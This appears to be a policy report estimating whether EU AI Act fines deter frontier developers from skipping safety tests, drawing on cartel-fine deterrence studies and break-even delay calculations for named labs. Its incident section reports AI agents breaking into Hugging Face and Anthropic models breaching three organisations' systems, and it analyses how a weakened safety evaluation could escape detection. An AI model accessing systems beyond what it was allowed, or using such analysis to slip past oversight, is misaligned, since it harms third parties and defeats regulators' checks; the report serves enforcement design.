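Connor and Lande compared the sanctions on 75 cartels in the United States with an ideal penalty, which is the harm the cartels did divided by the chance of being caught. They counted company fines, fines on managers and payments to victims, and valued a year in prison or under house arrest at $6 million. On average, the sanctions came to 9–12% of the ideal using median overcharges and 16–21% using means. Only one cartel clearly received more than the ideal penalty, and half received less than 10% of it. In the article, they restate a calculation they published in 2012 and call for penalties about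 five times as large.

The low detection rate of cartels explains only part of why the average sanction was 21% of the ideal level. At a detection rate of 25%, a sanction of that size would equal 84% of the harm, so it would not have covered the damage even if the authorities had caught every cartel. Counting prison terms hardly changes this, because 48 of the 75 cases involved none.

In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier studied 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009 and called the fines moderate, regardless of the probability of detection. By their measure, only one of the 64 fines was large enough to deter. Allain and colleagues looked at 121 fines on individual firms between 2005 and 2010 and concluded that most were large enough.

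The gap exists mainly because the two sides treat time differently. Combe and Monnier multiply the cartel's yearly gain by the number of years it lasted, then divide by the yearly chance of detection. For a six-year cartel with a 13% yearly chance, the fine has to be 46 times the yearly gain. But this compares six years of profit with one year's risk of detection. With the six-year risk of 57%, the fine has to be 10.6 times the yearly gain.

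Even that is too high, because a cartel caught in its second year never earns the profits of years three to six. On average, a cartel that plans to run for six years collects profits for about 4.4 years. It faces a 57% chance of a fine, so the fine that cancels the expected profit is 4.4 ÷ 0.57, or 7.7 times the yearly gain. This equals 1 ÷ 0.13, and it would be the same for a cartel that planned to run for three years or twenty, because detection ends the profits.

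Allain and colleagues reach the same formula by a different route. They model a cartel as a game in which each member decides every year whether to stay. A member that stays earns another year of cartel profit but has a chance, α, of paying the fine. Once the fine exceeds the yearly gain divided by α, at least one member does better by leaving, and the cartel collapses. They assume α is 15%, which makes the necessary fine 6.67 times the yearly gain. With a yearly gain of 7% of sales, that is about 47% of one year's sales.

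They also chose assumptions that favour the cartel. In their model, firms care as much about distant profits as present ones and gain almost nothing by undercutting each other. If the members were less patient or had more to gain from cheating, a smaller fine would deter the cartel. In an earlier paper, Allain, Boyer and Ponssard revised the data and method in Combe and Monnier's study and found that 60% of the fines were large enough to deter.

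Other choices by Allain and colleagues make the fines look more effective than they probably were. They generally used each fine before the Commission reduced it for firms that confessed, although a firm deciding whether to join a cartel can expect some chance of a reduction. Their model also assumes that firms pay as soon as they are detected, and it ignores interest. If firms paid five years later and earned 10% a year in the meantime, the fine would have to be 12.4 times the yearly gain to deter the cartel, instead of 7.7 times.

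The 15% rate matters more than either. The formula should use the chance that the authorities catch the cartel, but 15% is roughly the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. At a true rate of 5%, the fine would have to be 20 times the yearly gain. At the 3–4% implied by Connor and Lande's assumption, it would have to be 26 to 31 times. Allain and colleagues tested rates only from 10% to 20%. With an overcharge and a normal mark-up over cost of 20% each, and customers who buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price, the share of sufficient fines was 33% at a 10% rate, 44% at 15% and 60% at 20%.

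A third group of results does not depend on the chance of detection. In a study summarized on the economics site VoxEU, Mario Mariniello of the Brussels think tank Bruegel examined Commission decisions from 2001 to 2012. He compared each firm's fine with its gain, assuming the firm was certain to be caught. On cautious assumptions, 27 of the 63 fines were smaller than the gain. When he assumed higher profits, 81% were. For those firms, a higher chance of being caught would not have made the expected fine exceed the gain.

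In a similar comparison, Allain and colleagues found that between 45% and 94% of fines took away the whole gain, depending on the overcharge and the mark-up. Mariniello found that 57% did so in his cautious case and 19% in the other. His method probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because he used the fines the Commission finally imposed and discounted them to the year the cartel began.

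| Study | Sanctions examined | Chance of being caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor and Lande | All sanctions on 75 cartels in the US | 25–30% over the cartel's life | Sanctions at 9–21% of the ideal level |
| Combe and Monnier | Commission fines in 64 cases, 1975–2009 | About 15% in one year, set against the gain of all years | 1 of 64 large enough to deter |
| Mariniello, on VoxEU | Commission fines on 63 firms, 2001–2012 | 100% | Fine below the gain in 43% or 81% of cases |
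| Allain and colleagues | Commission fines on 121 firms, before reductions, 2005–2010 | 15% a year, set against one year's gain | Roughly 30–80% large enough to deter |

### The size of the overcharge

The 30–80% range in the last row comes mostly from the overcharge, which Allain and colleagues could not observe and so varied from 5% to 30%. With a 10% mark-up and the same customer response as before, 83% of the fines were large enough to deter at an overcharge of 5%, 58% at 13%, 44% at 20% and 33% at 30%. The claim that most fines deter therefore depends on typical overcharges being well below 20%.

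John Connor, who has collected more overcharge estimates than anyone else, believes overcharges are higher. In *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices?*, he and Lande reported an average of 49% and a median of 25% in one set of studies, and an average of 31% and a median of 22% in a set of final verdicts in American courts. Connor's later data, with 1,705 estimates going back to 1700, have a median of 23%. American sentencing guidelines presume an overcharge of 10%.

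Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, reanalysed 1,119 overcharge estimates from Connor's database. The estimates range from zero to 1,800%, and dropping the largest 5% lowers the average for cartels that raised prices from 49% to 32%. About a third of the cases involve no proof or admission of guilt. Many estimates also attribute the whole difference between two prices to the cartel, even though costs or demand may have changed in between.

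Boyer and Kotchoni tried to correct for this by removing the influence of features that could affect only the estimate, such as the estimation method or whether the figure came from a newspaper or a journal. They kept the influence of features that could plausibly affect the true overcharge, such as how long the cartel ran and where. Their corrected estimates have a mean of 15.5% and a median of 16%.

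The two sides are closer than the averages suggest. The correction cuts the mean overcharge by two-thirds, but the median only from 23% to 16%. If customers keep buying the same amount, the typical gain falls from about 19% of sales to 14%, or by roughly a quarter. That doesn't reverse Connor and Lande's result, because the sanctions they found were at most a fifth of the ideal level. The correction matters more in the European debate, where many fines are close to the threshold.

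Neither side is neutral about the evidence. Marcel Boyer co-wrote both the paper that finds most European fines sufficient and the one that lowers the overcharge estimates, and Connor helped to build both the database and the case for higher penalties. The court verdicts are a useful check because judges and juries heard both parties, but few cartel cases reach a final verdict, and those that do may be unusual. A median overcharge between 16% and 23% seems the safest estimate. If the median is in that range and the detection rate is 15%, fewer than half of the 121 European fines would probably have deterred the firms that paid them.

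### The 10% cap

European law limits a cartel fine to 10% of the company's total turnover in the year before the decision. The Commission calculates the fine by taking up to 30% of the firm's sales in the affected market during the cartel's last full year and multiplying this by the number of years the infringement lasted. It then adds 15–25% of a year's sales as a further deterrent. If a firm sold only the cartel's product, a rate of 18% over six years plus an addition of 20% would come to 128% of a year's sales, which the cap would reduce to 10%.

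The cap applied in four of the 13 largest cases that Allain and colleagues examined. In the hydrogen peroxide cartel, it cut the fine on one producer, Solexis, from €31 million to €25.6 million, 10% of its €256 million turnover.

Mariniello's cautious estimate of the yearly gain from a cartel is 7.4% of sales. If the chance of detection is 13% a year, a fine must be 57% of a year's sales to deter the cartel. That is almost six times the cap for a firm that sells only the cartel's product. A fine at the cap would deter such a firm only if the authorities had about a 74% chance of catching it each year. The cap is much less of an obstacle to deterring a conglomerate, because a fine below it can still be large enough if the cartel's product brings in less than about 18% of the group's turnover.

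Once a fine reaches the cap, further years of collusion don't increase it, so long-running cartels become more profitable. The AI Act also caps fines as a share of turnover, at a lower limit of 3%. An independent lab that sells only access to its models resembles the single-product firm, while Google is closer to the conglomerate.

### Confessions and private damages

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to give cartel members a reason to confess. The first member to report the others escapes the fine, and in the EU, firms that report later can have their fines cut by up to half. The United States had such a programme before 1993, but the authorities had so much discretion over who benefited that only about one firm a year applied. A reform in 1993 made immunity nearly automatic for the first firm to come forward, if the authorities didn't already know of its part in the cartel.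 The EU introduced its own programme in 1996, and by about 2008 roughly two-thirds of the Commission's recent formal charges against cartels were based on confessions.

Leniency makes leaving a cartel more attractive, because a member that undercuts the others and reports the cartel no longer risks that year's fine. In the model of Allain and colleagues, this lowers the fine needed to deter the cartel from 6.67 to 5.67 times the yearly gain. A higher chance of detection would have a larger effect. If confessions raised it from 15% to 20%, the necessary fine would fall to four times the yearly gain.

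Leniency can also make cartels more attractive to join, since a member may expect to profit for some years and then confess first. Allain and colleagues argue that a well-designed leniency programme still has a positive effect overall, and cite proposals to pay informants, including individual employees. Connor and Lande recommend rewarding whistle-blowers, but warn that some cartels may foresee betrayal by a weak member and set up punishments to prevent it.

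The evidence on cartel detection is mixed. Park and colleagues found that leniency programmes had raised the detection rate, but Ormosi found that cooperation between European and American authorities had probably done more to raise it. The lifetime method can't settle the question because it assumes that the detection rate never changes.

In the United States, customers can also sue a cartel for three times their losses. If every victim collected in full, damages alone would outweigh the gain whenever the authorities and courts caught more than a third of cartels. But most cases settle for much less. In 71 American cases, the median settlement was 37% of the victims' actual losses and the mean was 65%, according to Connor and Lande. Courts don't add interest for the years before judgment, so a firm gains by dragging out the case. A firm that wins leniency can still be sued, so damages partly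 offset the incentive to confess.

Private suits mostly increase the penalty after a breach has been discovered. They seldom uncover cartels, because victims who sue without a prior conviction have to prove the collusion themselves.

### How far the comparison reaches

Many cartel cases start when one member firm confesses and reports the others. These confessions have no direct equivalent when a developer skips a safety test, because it can do so without an accomplice. Whether leniency could work for AI developers is a separate question. The developer's employees may know about the missing test, but an employee who reports it usually has more to lose than a firm that wins immunity.

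Cartels are also easier to notice from outside. Customers can see suppliers' prices rise together, but they can't tell which of two chatbots went untested. For both reasons, yearly detection rates for cartels may overestimate the chance that a skipped test is detected.

On the other hand, cartels can form in any industry, while the AI Office oversees only a few providers and can ask each one for its test records. A developer that skipped tests it has to document must either admit this or forge a record. An investigator who knows where to look could find skipped tests much faster than a secret agreement in a market that nobody suspected.

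The cartel formula fails for AI in one respect. Detection ends a cartel's profits, so a fine of 7.7 times the yearly gain is enough at a 13% detection rate. A developer's head start survives detection, so the fine must exceed the whole gain divided by the chance of detection while the breach can still be discovered. The table shows the result without allowing for appeals or delay.

| Time during which the breach can be discovered | Fine needed at 13% a year | Fine needed at 5% a year |
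|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.7 times the gain | 20 times the gain |
| 3 years | 2.9 times the gain | 7 times the gain |
| 6 years | 1.8 times the gain | 3.8 times the gain |

If developers must keep their test records and regulators can examine them years later, a breach stays discoverable for longer and a smaller fine is enough to deter it. If the regulator loses interest once a newer model replaces the old one, the first row is more accurate. With the middle values from the GDPR record (0.7 for the paid share and 0.5 for the delay discount), a €100 million fine for a breach that stays discoverable for six years would have an expected cost to the developer of between €9 million and €20 million on the day of the breach. If the breach stays discoverable for only one year, the expected cost would be between about €2 million and €5 million.

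The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models as well as cartel law, so the slowness of its cartel cases is directly relevant. Mariniello found that its cartel proceedings took four to six years after an investigation opened. Counting the years before discovery, a firm could expect its punishment 10 to 20 years after it decided to break the law, by which time the managers responsible might have retired. Using a discount rate of 5%, he estimated that cutting the investigation time to zero would raise the present value of the average fine by 23%, from €20.3 million to €24.9 million. For a developer that earns 20% a year on its capital, the same saving in time would roughly double the present value of the fine.

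## How a breach of an AI safety rule would be found and proved

Estimates of q, the chance that a breach ends in a penalty, range from 0.01 to 0.2 based on the GDPR record, and cartel studies give yearly detection rates from about 3% to 17%. Neither range comes from an industry with a few dozen firms and its own regulator. No model provider appears to have gone through the whole enforcement process under the AI Act yet, so the best available method is to trace a hypothetical breach through that process and see where the case would stall.

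Suppose a developer has to test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A proper test takes four weeks and the launch is two weeks away, so the team runs a shorter version, gets a reassuring result and writes it up. This breach leads to a fine only if someone outside the team notices it, the AI Office opens and pursues a case, and its investigators prove both the breach and at least negligence. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives q.

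### Asking the developer

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can start by demanding documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider complies. It first used this power in August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to AI model providers by 26 August, though accounts of the exact date differ. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the Commission's own statements rule that out. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, and said that they had gone out that week. A spokesman confirmed them the same day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies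 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The confusion may have begun because 29 August was a Saturday and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the Commission. Most questions concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal approaches. A smaller group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, had to answer safety questions about how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv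 that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so a request is not a sign of suspicion.

The Commission has not named the recipients, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. He said the companies had received simple requests for information and that dialogue with all of them continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

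Every request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Mondaq says a company that doesn't reply risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover at once, while Euractiv says a second request has to come first. Mondaq's reading fits the wording of Article 101 better, but the regulator calls its letters "simple", so it would probably write again before fining anyone.

According to ECO, the companies had replied by 9 November, 77 days after the first questions were probably sent, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers. Three days earlier, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about their escaped models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that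 new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the Commission as investigating both companies, but in November Virkkunen mentioned only requests for information.

A request like this would probably not expose the shortened test. The developer would send its written report, which describes a test with a good result, and an official would need some reason to doubt it. Requests work much better on a company that has no report to send. If a company lies in its answer, that is a separate ground for a fine, and the answer is a document that investigators can use later.

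### Who reads the answers

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement. At least 30 companies received requests, so that is enough for about one person to work on each company for a year. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to enforcement, they would roughly double its staff.

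Those 35 people have other work too, including enforcing the rules on developers' own chatbots and on AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can get outside help from a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

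In one person-year, a reviewer could read a company's safety documents closely and compare them with those of its rivals, and might notice a test that was half as long as everyone else's. But that is too little time to repeat the tests of every model, since the leading developers release several a year. Touzet therefore wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would raise q for them and lower it for everyone else, which seems right if the aim is to prevent the worst accidents.

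### Testing the model directly

If the answers are not good enough, the Commission can test the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that host the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing. It can also appoint independent experts to run the tests.

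Some testing already happens without these formal powers. In May, before the powers took effect, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point after four or five meetings, according to TVN24's *Giganci AI w dialogu z UE*. By mid-September, Regnier said the EU had access to most of the latest models and that its cybersecurity agency was among those testing them, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

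The obvious way to investigate the shortened biological test is to run the full version. If the model gives dangerous help, the developer's reassuring report looks wrong, and the AI Office has a reason to open a case. But this would not prove that the developer was negligent. Testers get better at drawing abilities out of a model, so the developer could reply that nobody knew the successful technique at the time. The developer may also have updated the model since, and then the Commission would need the old version. A harmless result would not excuse the short test, though it would remove most of the motivation to bring a case.

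The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after a continuing breach ends, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A request for documents or access to the model, or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. In the cartel calculation, the fine needed to deter fell steeply as the period for discovery grew from one year to six, and the five-year legal period is near the top of that range. However, officials in 2031 may no longer care about a test of a 2026 model.

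### Employees and customers

The person most likely to know about the short test is an engineer who worked on it. The AI Office runs a whistleblower channel for people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as staff and contractors. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, whistleblowers can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

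Anonymity protects the engineer less than it seems to. If four people knew that the test had been cut short, the company can guess who reported it. An anonymous message with no documents attached gives the AI Office little more than a hint about what to ask next. Still, a precise hint helps an office that otherwise has to pick files at random a great deal, and sending one is less risky for the engineer than going to the press.

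Outsiders have a weaker position. The general complaints tool covers AI systems but not the duties of model providers, so a member of the public cannot use it to report a suspected skipped evaluation. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of those duties through a separate channel, but they must explain why they qualify, give their reasons and sign the form.

A company that builds its product on a supplier's AI model can easily tell if the supplier never sent the technical documentation the law requires. It can't see the supplier's safety tests, and it may not want to accuse a company its product depends on. If it does complain and the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them, which makes the case a little harder to drop quietly. These customers will probably complain about missing documentation, but very rarely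 about weak safety tests.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The summer's escapes are a few examples of how failures surface, although an escape is not the same as a breach of the Act.

Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's reporting.

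The Anthropic cases took longer to become public, as much as four months. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

| Incident | Who disclosed it | Time from the start to public disclosure |
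|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI as the source | 5 days for the attack, at least 9 for its origin |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months |

According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, and attacks on European, Australian and American sites, in a speech to the Scientific Panel in October.

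No regulator discovered the incidents in either row of the table. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires, but she told ECO that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits incident reporting, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and those that monitor least will notice the fewest.

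Like the samples of convicted cartels, this sample includes only those who were caught. Both incidents came out because an agent reached somebody else's computers, which creates a victim and usually a record on the victim's side. A shortened safety test creates neither unless the model later does harm. The incidents therefore suggest that a visible accident is discovered within days or months, but they provide almost no evidence about breaches that cause no visible accident.

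### Outside auditors

An auditor could notice the short test before anything went wrong, whether or not the Act requires the developer to hire one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal fairly quickly when a developer cooperates.

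The developer usually chooses the auditor and decides what to show it. An auditor hired to test a model for two weeks may never learn that the company's own team had planned four weeks of testing. The auditor may also owe the company confidentiality, in which case its doubts would stay in a private report unless the AI Office requested the report.

Auditing also shrinks the pool of independent experts the Commission can hire. When it picks one, it has to consider any contract the expert had with an AI provider in the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test a model for biological risk, and many of them have presumably worked for the developers.

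An open letter to EU leaders in November complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter, from several civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Its signatories want stricter enforcement, but their description seems accurate, because every route described so far, apart from the Commission's own tests and a whistleblower's message, begins with a document the developer wrote.

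### Proving the breach

If somebody does notice, the AI Office must then show that a two-week test broke a law that does not specify four weeks. Article 55 requires testing that reflects "the state of the art", and experts can honestly disagree about how much testing that takes. The developer only needs to find a few respectable experts who think two weeks was enough.

The easiest cases will involve a broken promise. If the developer signed the Code of Practice and wrote in its own safety framework that it would run the four-week test, investigators can compare that promise with the record.

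Even a written promise can lead to an argument about its meaning. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. It claimed that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. Both sides relied on the same published text. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, and his office usually neither confirms nor denies an investigation, so outsiders may never learn what became of a complaint unless he goes to court.

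Another difficulty is that the Act may not cover models a company has not released, even after an escape. Knowing what happened may therefore not be enough to prove a breach. OpenAI has published its own account of the Hugging Face attack, but whether the company broke European law is still unsettled.

A skipped test can leave no trace, but developers have a duty to document tests, so a missing record is itself evidence. Weakened tests are harder to prove because they produce a full set of records. A team can ask the model too few questions, use clumsy prompts or test an earlier, less capable version, and the report will look much like an honest one. Investigators then have to rely on internal messages, the people involved, or a comparison with the team's tests of earlier models. Fault also matters, and an email that reads "we don't have time for the full test" would settle it. Without such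 evidence, the developer can claim it made an ordinary mistake.

### Estimates of q

The table gives values for each of the three steps in two breaches, a missing document (such as the summary of training data that every provider must publish) and the weakened evaluation. All the values are judgements, and only some are informed by data.

| | Missing document (low / middle / high) | Weakened evaluation (low / middle / high) |
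|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 0.9 / 0.95 / 1 | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 |
| The AI Office pursues a penalty | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 |
| It proves the breach and the fault | 0.9 / 0.95 / 1 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| **Sanction probability, q** | **0.04 / 0.18 / 0.5** | **0.005 / 0.05 / 0.28** |

The chances used here for noticing a weakened evaluation come from the cartel studies. A 5% yearly chance gives a 5% chance overall if the AI Office loses interest after one year, and 23% over the full five years. A 13% yearly chance gives 50% over five years. It isn't clear whether a weakened evaluation is easier or harder to notice than a cartel.

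Anyone can see that a document is missing, so a fine depends on the regulator's willingness to punish. A company that receives a letter about its missing training summary can publish one the following week, and most officials would call that a success. The middle value of 0.2 is based on the GDPR, under which about 18% of enforcement measures in cross-border cases were fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, also expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. The high value applies if the Commission wants to make an early example of a company, perhaps one that ignored several letters.

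The chances in the second row are higher because the AI Office would presumably take a weakened biological test more seriously than a late summary. The chance of proof is the least certain entry, because no court has yet decided what the state of the art requires.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that the steps are independent, and sometimes they aren't. If the engineer sends the AI Office the message in which a manager ordered the shorter test, that message both reveals the breach and helps prove it. With a 0.8 chance that the AI Office pursues the case and a 0.8 chance that it wins, q would be 0.64. If the model causes a visible accident, the AI Office is certain to notice but must still prove the breach, and the middle values give a q of 0.25. A developer that cuts a test short is therefore betting mostly that its staff will keep quiet and that the model will not do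 what the full test was meant to detect.

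## Whether the maximum fine exceeds the gain for a frontier developer

Most of the gain from skipping safety work is saved time, so it is useful to measure a fine in days. The break-even delay is the number of days of postponed release at which the gain from skipping the work equals the expected sanction. If obeying the law would delay release by more than that, the developer makes more money by breaking it.

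### From a fine to a number of days

A developer has yearly sales of R, assumed for now to be the same as last year's. The largest fine it can face is c × R, where c is the ceiling as a share of turnover. Its expected sanction is q × a × d × c × R, where q is the sanction probability, a is the paid share and d is the delay discount.

While the release waits, the developer loses a share of its daily sales, u, so each day of waiting costs it u × R ÷ 365. If D days of this loss equal the expected sanction, R cancels out and

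D = 365 × (q × a × d) × c ÷ u.

The maximum European fine for model providers is 3% of annual turnover. If the fine were certain and immediate and the developer lost all its sales while it waited, the fine would equal the sales lost in a delay D of 365 × 0.03, or about 11 days. Losing all sales fits a company whose only product is the one waiting for release.

An established developer loses much less per day of delay because it keeps selling its older models, but its fine is also uncertain and late. With the values from the first worked example (q = 0.2, a = 0.7 and d = 0.62), q × a × d is 0.087. If the developer loses 10% of its sales while it waits, D is about 9.5 days. The result barely changes because uncertainty and lateness reduce the value of the fine by 91%, while continued sales reduce the cost of the delay by 90%.

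This balance does not hold for a growing developer, because the maximum fine depends on an earlier year's sales. If today's sales are g times the turnover used to set the maximum, D shrinks by a factor of g. If g is 3.5, the 9.5 days fall to about 2.7. OpenAI's training pause in August lasted 14 days, and its customers waited at least 17 days longer than planned for GPT-6.2.

### Measured and assumed inputs

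Of the five inputs in the formula, only c is known exactly, because Article 101 fixes it. The values of q, a and d are assumptions informed by the GDPR record. A q of 0.2 is high for a hidden breach, since the middle estimate for a weakened safety evaluation was 0.05. With q at 0.05, the 9.5 days fall to 2.4.

The 10% for u is also an assumption, but it can be checked roughly against sales in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, according to September data in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had only begun to release the model that month, so a new flagship can win a tenth of this market within weeks. Some of that money must have come from customers who were already paying for OpenAI's older models, and OpenAI would have kept those sales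 even if it had delayed the release.

The other check is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone.

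If OpenAI's whole shortfall was in sales and came from the missing model, u would be almost 25% of its actual sales. That is surely too high, because Anthropic had released a strong new model in late September and would have taken customers from OpenAI anyway. Together, the two checks make 10% look reasonable and 20% possible.

### Four developers

Anthropic's turnover is the best documented of the private laboratories', because it had to publish the figures before selling shares. Its turnover was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its amended filing gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter. If October's rate holds through December, its 2026 turnover will be about $53 billion.

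The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that an unnamed person told Bloomberg third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI declined to comment. The reported growth implies revenue of about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and, if the other quarters averaged the same, roughly $14 billion for that year. For 2026, the losses and margins in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. Assuming $6 billion for the first quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth, revenue for the year comes to about $35 billion.

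Alphabet, Google's parent company, had sales of $357 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026), after $403 billion in all of 2025. It doesn't report separate sales for its Gemini models, so the table uses sales from its cloud division, which sells the models to businesses. The small developer in the table is invented.

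The table assumes a breach in late 2026, the maximum fine, q × a × d = 0.087 and u = 0.1.

| Developer | 2025 turnover | Sales at stake, yearly rate | Ceiling on 2025 turnover | Break-even delay if 2025 counts | Break-even delay if 2026 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $14 billion (assumed) | $50 billion (reported) | $420 million | 2.7 days | 6.7 days |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion (measured) | $81 billion (measured) | $138 million | 0.5 days | 6.3 days |
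| Alphabet | $403 billion (measured) | $123 billion, cloud only (measured) | $12.1 billion | 31 days | 38 days |
| Small developer | €20 million (assumed) | €40 million (assumed) | €15 million | 119 days | 119 days |

If the ceiling depends on sales in the year before the breach, the 2025 columns apply, and the Commission could fine Anthropic at most $138 million for skipping a test in December 2026. The company takes in that much in about 15 hours. If the ceiling instead depends on sales in the year before the decision, which seems more likely, it would be about $1.6 billion for a decision in 2027.

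Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's method raises its maximum fine and its daily sales by about the same proportion, so it hardly affects the break-even delay. But Anthropic would face a larger maximum fine than a rival that had the same customers and used OpenAI's method.

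### Why the ceiling weighs more on Google

Alphabet's break-even delay is several times longer than OpenAI's because most of its sales don't depend on its AI models. Its cloud division took in $30.7 billion of the group's $127.6 billion in the third quarter, or 24%, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). If a late Gemini model costs the division 10% of its sales, group sales fall by only 2.4%. The maximum fine is still 3% of the whole group's turnover, including advertising, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the law.

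The ceiling would probably deter Google less than the 31-day figure suggests. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with increasing the number of searches people make, so a late model could also reduce search advertising revenue. If Google lost 5% of its search revenue as well as 10% of its cloud revenue, the break-even delay would fall to about 15 days. On the other hand, the cloud division also sells storage and chips, and those sales may not depend on when a Gemini model is released.

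On paper, small developers face the highest maximum fines relative to their turnover. In the text that Hannes Snellman reproduces, the rule that gives small firms the lower of two maximum fines covers only Article 99. Under Article 101 the higher maximum applies, so a developer with €20 million in sales could be fined €15 million, or 75% of its turnover. The Commission would be unlikely to impose that much, since the fine must be proportionate. Much of a young company's gain may also come from outside its sales, because investors might value it far more highly after a successful launch.

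### A $1 million penalty

A state penalty of $1 million would not outweigh even a one-day delay at either of the large laboratories. If a delay puts 10% of sales at stake, even a certain and immediate penalty would offset 65 minutes of delay at Anthropic and an hour and three-quarters at OpenAI. If a court counted 30 violations and fined Anthropic the maximum of $30 million, the fine would offset about 32 hours of delay.

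For a developer at California's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty that was certain to be imposed would cancel the gain from avoiding about a week of delay. Multiplying by the same 0.087 to allow for escape, appeals and late payment reduces that to about 15 hours. The penalty may still be enough to make a developer publish a document or report an incident, since either costs far less than holding back a product.

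### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 9.5-day case and changes one input at a time. The ranges come from the earlier estimates for GDPR fines, weakened evaluations and lost sales.

| Input | Least favourable to the regulator | Break-even delay | Most favourable to the regulator | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction probability, q | 0.005 | 0.2 days | 0.28 | 13.3 days |
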